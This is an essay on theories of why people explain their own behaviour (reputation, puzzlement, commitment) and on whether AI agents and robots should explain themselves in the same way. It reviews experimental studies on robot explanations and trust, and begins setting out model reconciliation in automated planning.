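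When the researchers described the trick afterwards, 46 per cent of participants said that they had noticed it, and the analysis leaves them out. People who had solved the problem were twice as likely to notice as people who hadn't. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* suggests that some of the remaining participants weren't paying much attention to the problems or to their own answers. Inattention may have played a part, but it alone wouldn't lead people to reject bad arguments more often than good ones. It seems a more serious problem that the participants weren't very open-minded. They rejected 43 per cent of the good arguments, perhaps because they wanted to defend the answer that they took to be theirs. The experiment is therefore better evidence that listeners are demanding than that they are unbiased.

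Trouche and colleagues note that people are also lenient towards others' arguments when they already agree with the conclusion. Klara's friends may accept "something came up", but someone who considers her unreliable will want details.

Group experiments support the idea that arguments can persuade people when answers alone do not. In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier gave large groups a reasoning problem whose right answer seems wrong at first. The right answer spread through groups that could discuss the problem, but spread little or not at all when people could only show one another their answers.

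Giving the correct reasoning is not always enough to change someone's mind, however. Laura Macchi and Maria Bagassi, two critics of Mercier and Sperber, used a problem about a man who buys a horse and sells it at a profit, then buys it back for more than he sold it for and sells it at a profit again. Some people subtract the difference between the first sale and the second purchase as if it were a loss. Seeing the correct calculation didn't change their minds, because their own calculation already contained it, but an explanation that addressed the supposed loss did. Mercier and Sperber reply that these people were talking to an experimenter, and that in a group discussion someone might have found out where the others had gone wrong. The result still suggests that explainers need to know what the other person has misunderstood.

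All these experiments use puzzles, where people can check an argument by thinking it through. Mercier and Sperber say that a scoundrel's mathematical proof should convince a competent audience as well as a saint's would. In an experiment they report, people evaluated equally strong arguments from sources they trusted or distrusted, and the source seemed to make no difference. But explanations of one's own conduct often depend on facts that listeners can't check by reasoning. The club can judge whether a doctor's appointment would be a good reason for Klara to miss a meeting, but it has to take her word that she had one. Giving a reason therefore overcomes distrust much less well when the reason is a private fact about the speaker.

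### Why spread one's own beliefs?

In *What is the Function of Reasoning?*, the philosopher Sinan Dogramaci (2020) doubts that the theory explains the bias it sets out to explain. Dogramaci grants that people would gain from being able to make others believe whatever suited them. But the bias instead helps people spread the beliefs they already have, which need not be an advantage. If you convince your neighbours that you know where to find good food, they may help you gather it, or they may eat it before you get there.

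Dogramaci goes through the possible cases. Suppose you and a listener have the same evidence about tomorrow's weather but disagree. You gain nothing by winning the argument, since you are as likely as the listener to have misjudged the evidence. If you have extra evidence and know it, you can share it without needing a bias toward your own view. If you have extra evidence without knowing it, a habit of pushing your view might help, but it would also make you push your view when your evidence was worse.

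After reading a draft, Mercier replied that it is best for both sides to start by assuming that they are right and then let listeners sort the true beliefs from the false. Dogramaci asks why this would work better than yielding readily when someone disagrees. Mercier and Sperber's book has a partial answer, in a story about two engineers choosing between a suspension bridge and a cantilever. If each argues for the design they favour and then listens to the other, each has to find only half the arguments. Dogramaci replies that bridges are unusually difficult. The arguments for and against most everyday choices are easy to find, and when people miss them, it is usually because of the bias.

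This objection is serious for the half of the theory about persuasion, but weaker against the half about justification. Klara benefits if the club believes she is reliable, whether or not that belief benefits the club, so it makes sense that she looks for reasons in her own favour.

Dogramaci has a separate objection to that half. Mercier and Sperber think that the reasons people give are often not what moved them to act, and Dogramaci asks what real benefit could come from announcing such reasons. He says that answering "to manage one's reputation" is like answering that people sleep in order to rest. This seems unfair regarding the speaker, because Mercier and Sperber do say that a good reputation brings partners to cooperate with. It is harder to see why listeners should take notice. If Klara picks her reasons for how good they sound, the club learns little about her from hearing one.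 Mercier and Sperber write that reasons also express commitments and create expectations, which could be the benefit to listeners, but Dogramaci notes that their main discussion of all this takes up only three and a half pages of the book.

These disputes are about why the ability to reason evolved. People could use reasons to protect their reputations today even if the ability evolved for something else. Mercier and Sperber acknowledge that people also give reasons to show which side they are on or to raise a group's morale, but they don't count these among the functions for which reason evolved, because people can do both without giving reasons.

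The need to justify themselves can also affect what people choose to do. According to Mercier and Sperber, people who have no strong intuition about a choice tend to pick the option that is easiest to justify, even if it isn't the best one. To test this in a given case, they suggest checking, among other things, whether the tendency grows when people know they will have to account for the choice and shrinks when they are distracted. Someone in Klara's position might drag herself to the club with a fever because "I felt a bit unwell" sounds like a weak excuse.

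If reputation is the motive, people should also explain themselves less to those whose opinion can't hurt them. Mercier and Sperber's discussion of how children learn to argue includes an observation that fits this. They say that outside the middle and upper classes of rich societies, adults seldom exchange reasons with children and mostly give them orders, which they feel no need to justify.

### Choosing words to make an impression

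Klara can give several true explanations of the same absence, and each will make a different impression. *Conceptual Structure and Social Functions of Behavior Explanations* (Malle, Knobe, O'Laughlin and colleagues, 2000) reports two experiments on this. In one, people changed specific features of their explanations when they wanted to make a particular impression. In the other, listeners used those features to infer what the explainer was trying to achieve.

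In their later work on how people explain themselves and others, Malle and colleagues describe features of these explanations, including the choice between a reason and a causal history. Suppose Klara stayed at home on purpose. If she gives a reason, such as "I had a report to finish", she presents herself as someone who weighed her options and made a choice. If she gives a causal history instead, such as "I've never been good with commitments", her absence sounds as if it was caused by forces she doesn't control.

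Speakers can also choose which kind of reason to give. Citing a belief draws attention to the agent's thinking, and earlier findings suggest that it can make the agent look rational. Citing a desire draws attention to what the agent wants or lacks, and can make the action seem less calculated. Someone explaining why she stayed at home could give a belief reason, "You were only choosing next month's book," or a desire reason, "I wanted a quiet evening." If she worries about seeming cold, she might prefer the second, even though the first makes her look more sensible.

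A smaller feature is whether the speaker adds "I thought". Klara could say "I stayed at home because you were only choosing a book" or "I stayed at home because I thought you were only choosing a book". Both cite the same belief, but the second suggests that she no longer holds it. She might choose the second if the club had in fact held a long discussion and she wanted to admit her mistake. Malle and colleagues say that in English, adding "I wanted" doesn't distance the speaker from a desire in the same way, since "I rushed because I wanted to be on time" and "I rushed to be on time" mean nearly the same.

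The last of the six studies by Malle and colleagues suggests how much a speaker's aims can affect an explanation. Observers explaining someone else's intentional actions gave 1.04 reasons on average. Comparable observers who were trying to manage an audience's impression of them gave 1.81, about as many as people explaining their own actions (1.79). The number of causal histories hardly changed. Not knowing other people's reasons therefore can't be the only cause of the gap between how people explain themselves and how they explain others. Observers can give more reasons when it suits their purpose, though this doesn't show that the extra reasons are correct.

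People asked to manage the impression they made gave an average of 1.96 reasons, only slightly more than the 1.79 given by people who weren't asked to. Perhaps people are usually trying to make a good impression when they explain themselves, even without being asked. Or perhaps the participants had simply told the researchers all the reasons they had.

### Excuses and justifications

In 1968 the sociologists Marvin Scott and Stanford Lyman divided the accounts people give of their own questionable behaviour into excuses and justifications. Someone who offers an excuse admits that the act was bad but denies full responsibility for it, as when a person who missed a meeting says "My car broke down". Someone who offers a justification accepts responsibility but denies that the act was bad. The person who missed the meeting would be offering a justification if they said "My father was ill and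 I chose to stay with him".

When Klara says she missed the club for a doctor's appointment, she could be offering an excuse or a justification. If Tuesday evening was the doctor's only free slot, she is saying that she had no real choice. If she chose that time because she thinks her health matters more than the club, she is asking the others to agree with her priorities. A listener who mistakes one for the other will respond badly, for instance by offering sympathy when she wants agreement.

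Excuses and justifications also become less effective in different ways when people repeat them. After a third breakdown, the members may believe Klara's excuse and still conclude that they can't rely on her to get there. If she misses a third meeting to be with her father, they can expect her to keep putting him first, and they have to decide whether they mind.

The distinction between excuses and justifications only partly matches the one between causes and reasons. Many excuses cite a cause, like the broken car, and justifications usually cite a reason. But "I thought we were meeting on Thursday" mentions a belief and is still an excuse, because Klara uses it to show that she didn't miss the meeting on purpose.

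Mercier and Sperber argue that people explain themselves to protect their reputations. This covers excuses as well as justifications, because an excuse can protect a reputation without presenting the action as right. Being "too tired to think", for example, can make a bad answer look less stupid without supporting it. Their more detailed theory of how people produce and evaluate good reasons fits justifications better than excuses.

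### Relieving puzzlement

Andrews holds that an explanation succeeds once the behaviour no longer puzzles the recipient, and sometimes this happens without anyone saying anything. If you see a man walking unsteadily down the street and talking to himself, you may wonder what is wrong with him until you notice he is wearing a phone earpiece.

Klara's statement relieves the book club's puzzlement. Her absence was odd because she attends regularly, and the appointment explains it. The friend in the original story could have done the same by telling the others about the appointment, so relieving puzzlement doesn't in itself require people to explain themselves. Klara is just likely to know best why she was absent.

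The members would be as satisfied with an invented appointment as with a real one if they believed in it, and people can even prefer a false explanation. Andrews quotes a mother who wrote to a question-and-answer website after finding a magazine with pictures of naked men in her seventeen-year-old son's room. She had concluded that a secret girlfriend had brought it into the house, and was worried about a pregnancy.

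Andrews describes what satisfies people and says less about why they give explanations. She mentions that people do so to impress an audience, condemn someone or ease their own discomfort, but these motives belong to the theories about reputation and impressions. Klara may explain her absence only as a kindness to people who are puzzled by it. She may also want to stop them gossiping about it, which they will do once they stop wondering where she was.

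### Giving a reason as a commitment

Some philosophers think that a person who gives a reason also takes on an obligation. Victoria McGeer argues that everyday talk about beliefs and desires regulates behaviour as well as describing it, because people try to act in line with what they say they think and want, and others hold them to it. This makes people easier to understand. In *Mindshaping* (2013), Tadeusz Zawidzki makes the related argument that people can predict one another largely because they have shaped one another, through imitation, teaching and social norms, to behave predictably.

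On this theory, when Klara says she missed last Tuesday because of a doctor's appointment, she also implies that she would otherwise have come, and that she will come next week if she has no appointment. If she then stays home to watch television, the others can reproach her both for staying away and for misleading them. A different reason would have created different expectations. If she had said that she now spends Tuesdays with her father, the others would not expect her next week.

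Commitment is one answer to Dogramaci's question about what listeners gain. A reason can be useful to them even if it isn't what moved the speaker, as long as she then acts as if it were. Suppose Klara made up the appointment because she had forgotten about the meeting and was ashamed to say so. The club now expects her next Tuesday. She knows this and makes sure to come, so her false explanation still helped the members predict what she would do.

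Zawidzki gives the example of a scout in an early human group who reports a herd to the north. The group goes there and finds no animals. The scout's report worked like a promise, and he has broken it. Zawidzki thinks the scout can repair his reputation by talking about his beliefs. He can say that it was dark and that he went south while believing he was going north.

Andrews disputes part of this in The Brains Blog's *Explaining without language*. She thinks the scout could just say "this is the wrong place", or point south and say "north". He could also do without language by leading the hunters back to the landmark where he took a wrong turn and gesturing for them to go the other way. They would learn as much from this as from a statement about his beliefs, and they would have no less reason to forgive him.

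In a reply under the post, Zawidzki accepts that animals without language may look for explanations, but doubts that they explain behaviour by beliefs and desires in the full sense. He argues that any behaviour is compatible with any particular belief, given suitable assumptions about the agent's other beliefs and desires. He imagines that people first explained behaviour this way as advocates, justifying someone's odd behaviour to rescue that person's status. This view is close to Mercier and Sperber's.

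The two philosophers disagree mainly about whether the scout needs language and the idea of belief. They agree that he has a reputation to repair. His gestures may help the hunters more than words would, because the gestures show which way to go. But an account of his beliefs is more useful for deciding whether to trust him next time. If darkness was the problem, the hunters can still rely on what he reports by day.

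Describing people's minds remains important even when explanations involve commitments. Spaulding argues in *Phenomenology of Social Explanation* that many of the social practices that critics offer as alternatives to explaining behaviour, including the use of stereotypes, partly rely on explaining it. If a friend says that Josh entered a long bicycle race because "he's a fitness junkie", the label explains his decision only because it suggests motives and habits that would lead a person to enter races. Similarly, the book club can hold Klara to her reason only if its members understand what she says she wanted.

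The idea of explanation as commitment rests mostly on examples like the scout's, but psychologists could test its central assumption. If it holds, people who have given a reason for an action should act in line with that reason more often afterwards than people who acted in the same way and said nothing. The effect should be weaker when nobody who heard the reason will see what they do later, as when a tourist gives a waiter an excuse for leaving early.

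### Where the theories disagree

The theories make different predictions if Klara's real reason would hurt people. Suppose she stayed away because she finds the discussions tedious. Saying so would end the club's puzzlement and help the members predict whether she would come again, but it would also offend them. She would tell them anyway if she explained herself only to be understood, but if she were protecting her reputation, she would give a different reason or a milder version of the real one, such as that she prefers novels to the biographies the club has been reading. Most people would probably hide or soften the real reason, which suggests that they usually care more about being well thought of than about being understood when the two conflict.

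A second test is an absence for which nobody blames her, say because the club has agreed that members may skip meetings without giving a reason. Klara then has little to justify, but the others may still find it odd that she of all people didn't come, and the host wants to know how many chairs to put out next week. If she explains anyway, she is more likely trying to clear up their puzzlement or help them predict whether she'll come next time. This test is less decisive, because she may still care whether the others think her considerate.

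Klara could also be sincere and mistaken. She tells the club that she was tired, and believes it, but she stayed away because she dislikes the member who was hosting. Her explanation relieves the others' puzzlement and protects her reputation as well as a true one would. But it is a poor guide to what she will do, because she doesn't know what she would have to overcome to keep her implied promise. The next time that member hosts, she will probably stay away again and believe that tiredness is the reason. A deliberate liar at least knows which story she has to live up to. Commitment can therefore make up for some false explanations but not all, and it works worst when the speaker has deceived herself.

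The theories are compatible in most ordinary cases because they describe different effects of the same sentence. When Klara says "I had a doctor's appointment", she can defend her reputation, present herself as someone who plans her week, stop the other members from being puzzled and lead them to expect her next Tuesday. But the theories imply different standards for a good explanation. By Andrews's standard, Klara has succeeded once the others believe her and stop wondering. Mercier and Sperber would expect the members to ask whether an appointment is a good enough reason for missing a meeting. If she has made a commitment, they won't know how good her explanation was until they see whether she comes next week.

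## The argument that AI should explain itself because people do

Many researchers who want AI systems to explain themselves point to the way people explain themselves to one another. Different researchers have contributed different parts of the argument, which we can put together like this:

1. People expect explanations from those they work with.
2. People treat AI agents as agents of the same kind.
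3. The purposes that explanations serve between people also apply when one party is an AI agent.
4. So AI agents should explain themselves, and should do it in the way people do.

You could agree that AI should explain itself but not that it should do so the way people do. You might think the booking assistant should explain why it chose the seven o'clock flight, but want a ranked list of every flight it considered, which no colleague would offer.

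### Sources of the argument

The research programme comes from Miller, who claims that models of how people explain decisions and behaviour to each other are a good starting point for explainable AI. This is a weaker claim than saying that AI systems should copy them. He complains that most researchers in the field rely on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. He thinks the people who build a decision-making model are poor judges of what a lay user needs because they understand the model best.

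Miller draws four main findings from the social sciences. First, people ask why one thing happened rather than another (the foil). Second, they select one or two causes from a very large number, and biases affect which ones they pick. Third, they find causes more satisfying than probabilities. If the assistant told you that most travellers in your position take the seven o'clock flight, you would still wonder why they do. Fourth, explanations are social, because explainers fit them to what they think the recipient already believes.

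The premise that people treat AI agents as agents is due mainly to Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle. In their 2017 paper, *How People Explain Action (and Autonomous Intelligent Systems Should Too)*, they reason that people assign human-like traits to artificial agents and will therefore expect explanations in the terms they use for human behaviour. Thellman and de Graaf write in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction* that this requires a robot to tell its intentional actions from accidents, then give reasons for the actions and only causes for the accidents. If the airline's page reloaded and moved the selection, for example, the assistant shouldn't say that it chose the early flight to get you there by nine.

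Katharina Rohlfing and colleagues make the more demanding proposal that explaining is a social practice in which the two parties work out together what needs explaining. In their example, an algorithm recommends an unusual combination of further training to a job seeker. She may want a justification so she can challenge the recommendation, or she may accept it and want to know what to do next. Her questions will also change as she learns more about the new field. A good explainer therefore keeps checking what the recipient has understood ("monitoring") and gives just enough help for the next step ("scaffolding"). At each point the explainer compares an estimate of what the recipient understands with what she should understand, and both the estimate and the target can change during the conversation.

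Rohlfing and colleagues cite an experiment in which pairs of people who couldn't monitor each other made eight times as many errors as pairs who could. The pairs were not explaining anything, and Rohlfing and colleagues say that researchers still need to check whether such findings hold for explanations. If the findings do hold, a well-written paragraph beside the booking would not be enough for the assistant to explain the way people do. It would also have to answer your follow-up questions and notice when you had misunderstood.

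Sreedharan and colleagues give this argument from human practice as the first of four reasons for making AI systems explainable. Their second reason is that people must be able to contest high-stakes decisions. Their third is that an AI system's estimate of what someone wants will always differ from what the person wants, and exchanging explanations lets the person correct the estimate when the difference matters. For example, if an assistant says it chose the early flight to save forty euros, you can tell it that you would rather pay more and sleep later.

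Their fourth reason is that explanations help people discover unexpected failures, especially in systems that learn from raw data. They mention reports that Facebook asked users who had watched a video of a Black man in an everyday situation if they wanted to see more videos about primates. That error was visible, but they point out that the system could have made the same mistake without users noticing, by slightly increasing the number of primate videos in their feeds.

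Only the first of these reasons depends on people explaining themselves to one another. Even if they never did, a loan applicant would need grounds for challenging a refusal, and engineers and users would need to find failures. The case for explainable AI could therefore hold even if the argument from human practice failed. But the other three reasons don't determine what form an explanation should take, and a table of figures might expose a failure better than a conversation would.

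### Whether people want explanations from machines

Wachowiak, Fenn and colleagues (2024), in *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?*, showed 186 participants 16 videos of people interacting with robots. The videos covered seven types of situation, including successful interactions, errors and tasks the robot was unable to do. After each video, participants said whether the robot should communicate and how, with options such as apologising, asking for help and explaining why it had acted as it did. This explanation was among the two highest-rated responses in every type of situation except when the robot acted normally and successfully. The other responses were useful in far fewer situations. Participants' general attitude towards robots was not significantly related to their preferences.

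*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) tested whether people want explanations more when a robot surprises them. Thirty-three people recruited from universities read descriptions of a kitchen robot doing something unexpected. In one, a user asks the robot to take the used cups from the table and load them into the dishwasher. The robot is nearer the table, but it goes to the dishwasher first and opens it. Participants rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted an explanation. Across the 120 responses, each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting one by 3.30 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.93 to 5.62).

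Wang and colleagues interpret this as participants being more than three times as likely to want an explanation, but odds are not probabilities. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 80 per cent corresponds to odds of 4. Their model also has a baseline of 0.22, which gives:

```
odds = 0.22 × 3.30^(surprise rating)
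probability = odds / (1 + odds)
```

If they entered the ratings as the numbers 1 to 5, the model implies the following:

| Surprise rating | Odds of wanting an explanation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (not at all surprised) | 0.73 | 42% |
| 2 | 2.4 | 71% |
| 3 | 7.9 | 89% |
| 4 | 26 | 96% |
| 5 (extremely surprised) | 86 | 99% |

Going from 1 to 2 makes a person about 1.7 times as likely to want an explanation, while going from 4 to 5 makes almost no difference. These probabilities are rough, because the confidence interval for the baseline runs from 0.07 to 0.70. The 120 responses also came from only 33 people, so they carry less information than 120 responses from different people would.

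Wang and colleagues wrote every scenario around an action they thought people wouldn't expect, so we can't infer from their results how often people want explanations in an ordinary day's work with a robot. The video study is more informative because it included normal, successful behaviour, and demand for explanations was lower there. In both studies, participants imagined or watched a robot without having a task of their own to finish, so even someone who was only mildly curious had no reason to decline an explanation.

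People may also want to know more than why. Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025), in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, collected 1,893 questions for household robots from 100 participants and sorted them into 12 categories and 70 subcategories. A robot that answered only why-questions would leave many of these unanswered.

The evidence supports a narrower premise than the argument uses. People say they want an explanation when a robot does something surprising or goes wrong, but they are much less interested when everything goes as expected.

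### What makes an explanation useful

Wang and colleagues also asked participants to rate six kinds of explanation for the robot's actions:

| What the explanation contained | Average usefulness, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| The key facts about the situation | 4.38 |
| The key facts and a redundant action | 4.06 |
| Many of the robot's current beliefs | 3.88 |
| Many of its current intentions | 3.34 |
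| Only its high-level goal | 1.59 |
| Only a specific action | 1.53 |

These ratings fit Miller's finding that people want an explanation to give a few selected causes. Someone who learns that the robot can't open the dishwasher while holding cups will see why it went to the dishwasher first. The goal of clearing the table doesn't explain that choice, because the user set the goal and the robot would have had it whichever way it went.

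*People attribute purpose to autonomous vehicles when explaining their behavior* (2025) reports a study in which 54 people explained what a vehicle did in 14 driving scenarios and another 382 judged the explanations. The second group preferred explanations that gave a purpose over those that described what would have happened if things had been different. How purposeful an explanation seemed was the best predictor of how good and trustworthy people found it. It made no difference whether they thought a person or a computer was driving.

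The two studies are easier to reconcile if we consider what the recipient of each explanation already knows. Someone watching a car change lanes may not know the purpose of the manoeuvre, whereas the kitchen robot's user knows its task but hasn't noticed an obstacle. This fits the idea that explanations correct a person's mental model, since the useful part of an explanation is whatever that mental model lacks.

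Wang and colleagues used their results to design a robot that decides when to explain itself. For each action, the robot stores a list of actions the user expects next. If its next action isn't on the list, the robot explains it and then adds it to the list. The robot can keep separate lists for different users, because the person who told it to clean the kitchen knows why it is heading there and another person may not.

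This prevents the robot from repeating itself, but it assumes that a sequence of actions needs only one explanation. If next week the robot opens the dishwasher first because a knife is sticking out of it, the user will assume the robot is making room for cups again.

### Machine and character

De Graaf and Malle (2019) later compared how people explain the behaviour of robots and humans. According to Thellman and de Graaf, this and related work shows that people spontaneously explain both with the same concepts, including beliefs and desires. But people agree less with one another about why a robot acted than about why a person did. The study of cars is further evidence that people apply the same standards to both.

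*The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) found that most of the human-like explanations people expected from robots cited perception, desire or thinking, and very few cited feelings or choices. Only two explicitly mentioned an alternative action. This is consistent with the view that explanations have foils, because speakers often leave the foil unspoken, but designers can't rely on users to name it.

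People can talk about a machine's beliefs without thinking it has a mind. Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, notes that many studies record people attributing mental states to robots, but few try to find out whether people believe the robots really have them. De Graaf and Malle's analysis of explanations wasn't designed to answer that question either.

Herbert Clark and Kerstin Fischer propose that people treat social robots as depictions of social agents. Stanford University's *New model seeks to explain how humans interact socially with robots* (2023) gives the example of a toy dinosaur that stretches its neck and closes its eyes when a person pats it. When it freezes, the person turns it over to check the batteries. They had been treating it as both a machine and a character, and turned their attention to the machine when the character stopped working. Someone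 who asks the booking assistant "why did you do that?" could likewise accept "the calendar feed was down" as an answer.

People can also expect too much of a machine's mind. Thellman and de Graaf describe an online experiment in which 155 people watched a man try to trick a robot called Pepper. While Pepper looked away, he moved a ball from under one cup to another. Nineteen per cent explained Pepper's behaviour by saying it believed the man was deceiving it. Robots of this kind arguably have no beliefs about what people are thinking. Those participants were also less willing to accept unfair offers from the robot in a negotiation task, so the attribution may have affected how they dealt with it.

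Explaining an AI system's behaviour in human terms could mislead people about how it reached a decision. If an assistant says "I thought you would want time with the client", you may conclude that it considered your wishes, when it only read a calendar entry. "Your calendar shows a meeting at nine" is just as easy to understand and doesn't imply that it considered them.

In *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, Graff argues, against some philosophers, that the methods of explainable AI don't reveal a model's reasons for its classifications. If he is right, a list of the inputs that counted most towards a loan refusal isn't a reason explanation, even if applicants take it for one. By contrast, Wang and colleagues' kitchen robot stores beliefs, goals and plans separately and uses them to select its actions, so an explanation that mentions them can describe part of how it actually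 chose what to do. Whether AI systems can explain themselves as people do therefore depends partly on how engineers have built them.

### Surprise, prediction and persuasion

Even if people talk about AI agents as they talk about one another, the purposes of human explanations may not all apply to AI. Resolving surprise applies most easily, because it depends on the recipient's state of mind. If an AI agent books you a surprisingly early flight, learning about the nine o'clock entry in your calendar makes sense of the booking just as it would if a person had made it.

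An assistant's explanations can also help people predict what it will do, as a colleague's do. For that, the explanations must cite what actually produced the booking, and the assistant must keep working the same way. A colleague's habits usually change slowly, but a company can replace the model behind an assistant overnight, and what you learned from last month's explanations may no longer apply. However, thousands of people may use the same assistant. If one of them learns that it gives the calendar priority over recent emails, all the others can benefit, whereas knowing how one colleague plans her trips is little help in predicting how another will.

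Persuasion doesn't require much of the speaker either. If Mercier and Sperber are right that arguments work because listeners can judge them on their merits, an argument from a machine can work too. *Robots in the moral loop*, a study of advice on ethical decisions in the military, supports this, because participants could accept an argument without trusting its source. Those advised by an AI system often questioned its moral authority, even when they agreed with its advice. When they followed the advice, they gave their own reasons, such as that fewer people would die.

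An argument is less effective when it depends on a fact that the recipient can't check by reasoning, as with Klara's doctor's appointment. You have to trust the assistant or look at the calendar to know that there is a meeting at nine.

### Justification without a reputation

Klara explains her absence to the book club partly because she will want the other members' goodwill next month. If they discover that she invented the doctor's appointment, she will lose some of it. A booking assistant has no standing among friends to protect. If users abandon it or its developers have to retrain it, the company bears the loss. When the assistant justifies a booking, the company's reputation benefits, and the company may care more about keeping you as a customer than about whether you understand the booking. You therefore have reason to examine the assistant's justification as carefully as you would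 a salesperson's.

People nevertheless respond to robots' justifications. Robots with social roles will sometimes face conflicting norms, so whatever they do will offend somebody. In *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* (2025), Elizabeth Phillips and Malle argue that robots should justify themselves in such cases, as people do.

*Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025) suggests that some explanations restore trust better than others. A human or robotic partner led participants into a hazard, then said either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had put the mission first and knowingly taken the fastest route. The first explanation is an excuse, and it restored trust in every respect the researchers measured. The second resembles a justification, and it restored trust in the partner's ability but not in its benevolence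 or integrity. The researchers found no difference between human and robotic partners, which supports the idea that people judge both in similar ways.

The wording of an explanation may matter less when it comes from a robot than when it comes from a person. *Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots' (Im)Moral Behaviors* tested robots that explained morally ambiguous behaviour as good, logical, normal, helpful to others or in their own interest. When people watched the robot on video, the choice of explanation made no significant difference to their moral judgments or trust. When the robot was in the room, the effects were still small, although people held it less responsible for some behaviours if it explained them as normal.

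*Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (2024) asked people to justify different kinds of deception by robots. They offered the fewest justifications when a robot concealed something about its own abilities or state, and in these cases they most often blamed someone other than the robot. This seems reasonable, since somebody would have had to install a hidden ability to record people in their homes, and that person has a reputation to lose and can answer for the decision.

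An AI system can therefore present a justification without having a reputation, and you can assess the justification on its merits. But the threat of losing face doesn't discipline the system as it does Klara, so something else has to, such as independent checks or a company's liability for false statements.

### Commitment without memory

A reason can also work as a commitment, as when Klara implies that she will come next week if she has no appointment. To keep it, she has to remember what she said and let it influence what she does. Suppose the assistant tells you that it chose the early flight only because of the nine o'clock meeting. If it keeps no record of the conversation, it can't act on what it said when it books the next trip. It may still behave consistently, because the same system with the same information will often make similar choices. But you would then be relying on how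 the system works, as you do when you expect a thermostat to switch on in the cold, and not on the assistant to keep a promise.

The reasons an assistant gives must constrain its later decisions, and somebody must put things right if they don't. Adding a memory is not enough, because the assistant could store every explanation it has given and never consult them.

Sreedharan and colleagues describe a requirement of this kind, which they call soundness. An explanation is sound if it is guaranteed to give the real reason for the decision. They think this also implies that the system will stand by the explanation and that the decision will change if the stated conditions no longer hold. If a bank's software refuses a loan because the applicant has no collateral, and the applicant then produces some, we can expect the bank to reverse the decision. The bank can keep the record, apply the rule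 and answer for any breach, as a manufacturer does with a warranty, so the software doesn't need to remember the applicant or care about keeping its word.

An explanation can be informative even if nobody vouches for it. The assistant's remark about the calendar can still correct your expectations and let you fix a wrong entry. But if nobody vouches for the remark, it is a report about only one booking, and you would still need to check the next one yourself.

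Experiments on robots' promises don't yet show how much people rely on those promises. Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, note that studies of robots' apologies, denials and promises have given mixed results. They suggest that people may respond differently because some see more of a mind in a robot than others do. In *When Robots Say No*, 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot that refused to help them immediately. Their trust fell about as much at first whether or not the robot explained its refusal, but it recovered better over time if the robot had explained. The players could see how the robot behaved afterwards, which may have given them reason to believe the explanation.

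### Wanting explanations and using them

Even if people want explanations from AI systems, they may not need them to do a task well. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (Luo, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on a different feature, how AI help is triggered, in which 66 people worked on sliding-block puzzles with an AI system that could make moves for them. In one version they pressed a button for help, and in the other help arrived after they had been idle for a time they had set. They did about equally well with both, but had a better opinion of the AI when it used the timer. Likewise, someone might enjoy a travel assistant's explanations without making better plans.

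Others doubt that people want explanations at all, and point to recommendations on social networks. Kambhampati, in *Explanations & Explainability*, quotes a senior figure in AI at Facebook as saying that "no one asks for an explanation!" But social network users have nobody to ask, and they can't ask about things they don't notice, such as a few extra primate videos in their feed. The remark is also poor evidence about whether people want explanations from an assistant that spends their money.

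Beretta and Rinzivillo (2026) make a more careful objection in *Not All Explanations Are Sought*. They argue that people decide whether to look at an explanation by estimating whether it will help them act, make them feel better or improve their understanding. These estimates are often wrong. Someone planning their finances with an AI assistant may skip the section on its limitations because it would make them anxious. Someone who has used an assistant for weeks may ignore its explanations because they think they already know how it works. Others seek too much explanation. For example, a user of a forecasting system may keep asking why it predicts a bad outcome that they can do nothing to prevent.

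Beretta and Rinzivillo report no experiment of their own, and their examples are hypothetical. Their objection still matters because it undermines the assumption that people will use an explanation once a system provides it. But people may still need explanations they don't use. For example, someone who avoids reading about the limitations of a financial plan may be the person who most needs to know them.

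*Less Interaction But More Explanation* (Jang and Sundar, 2026) argues that AI agents will not have less to explain as they become more capable. Jang and Sundar agree that people will exchange fewer routine messages with an agent that can carry out a whole task. But such an agent acts as well as answering questions, so an early mistake can affect every later step. People may also be less inclined to check the agent's decisions if they think it is merely carrying out their wishes.

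Jang and Sundar propose three kinds of explanation for these agents. One describes what the agent did, in what order and why. Another describes what the agent assumed and where it is likely to be wrong. The third covers how several agents working together reached a decision, because people may take agreement among them as a sign that the result is right. If one agent chooses your flight and another checks it, but both read the same outdated calendar, their agreement is not evidence that they have the right meeting time.

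This is also a position paper, and it argues from the risks of delegation without assuming that people will treat the agents as colleagues. A record of which agent performed each step, with its assumptions marked, is unlike anything your colleague would tell you about a flight. Jang and Sundar's reply therefore strengthens the claim that AI agents should explain themselves but weakens the claim that they should do it the way people do.

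An AI system can also give more explanation than anyone will read. Jang and Sundar say that ChatGPT's agent mode displayed so many steps that users could struggle to review them. They recommend letting people choose which explanations they see and when, and giving some explanations before the agent acts, particularly if a mistake would be expensive. If an assistant tells you that it will book the seven o'clock flight because you have a meeting at nine, you can correct the time before it pays for the ticket.

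## Explaining, or behaving as expected

If the assistant had booked the ten o'clock flight, as you expected, you would have had nothing to ask about. An AI agent that has some idea of what people expect can either do that or do something else and explain why. Researchers at Arizona State University have worked out a mathematical theory of this choice. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) introduced the theory's account of explanation, and Sreedharan and colleagues developed it further in their book.

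### Three models

The theory comes from automated planning, the part of AI that finds sequences of actions to reach a goal. A planning model lists the facts that can be true or false, which of them are true at the start, the goal, the available actions and the cost of each action. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can perform it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. A plan is valid if carrying it out achieves the goal, and optimal if no other valid plan costs less.

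Three models matter for explanation:

```
A     the agent's own model, which it plans with
P     the person's model of the agent
P'    the agent's estimate of P
```

P is the person's model of the robot, not of herself. She may know that she could step over a cable on the floor but believe that a robot couldn't. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that a robot therefore can't learn P just by watching how she acts. The robot also can't plan with P alone, because she may expect it to do things it can't.

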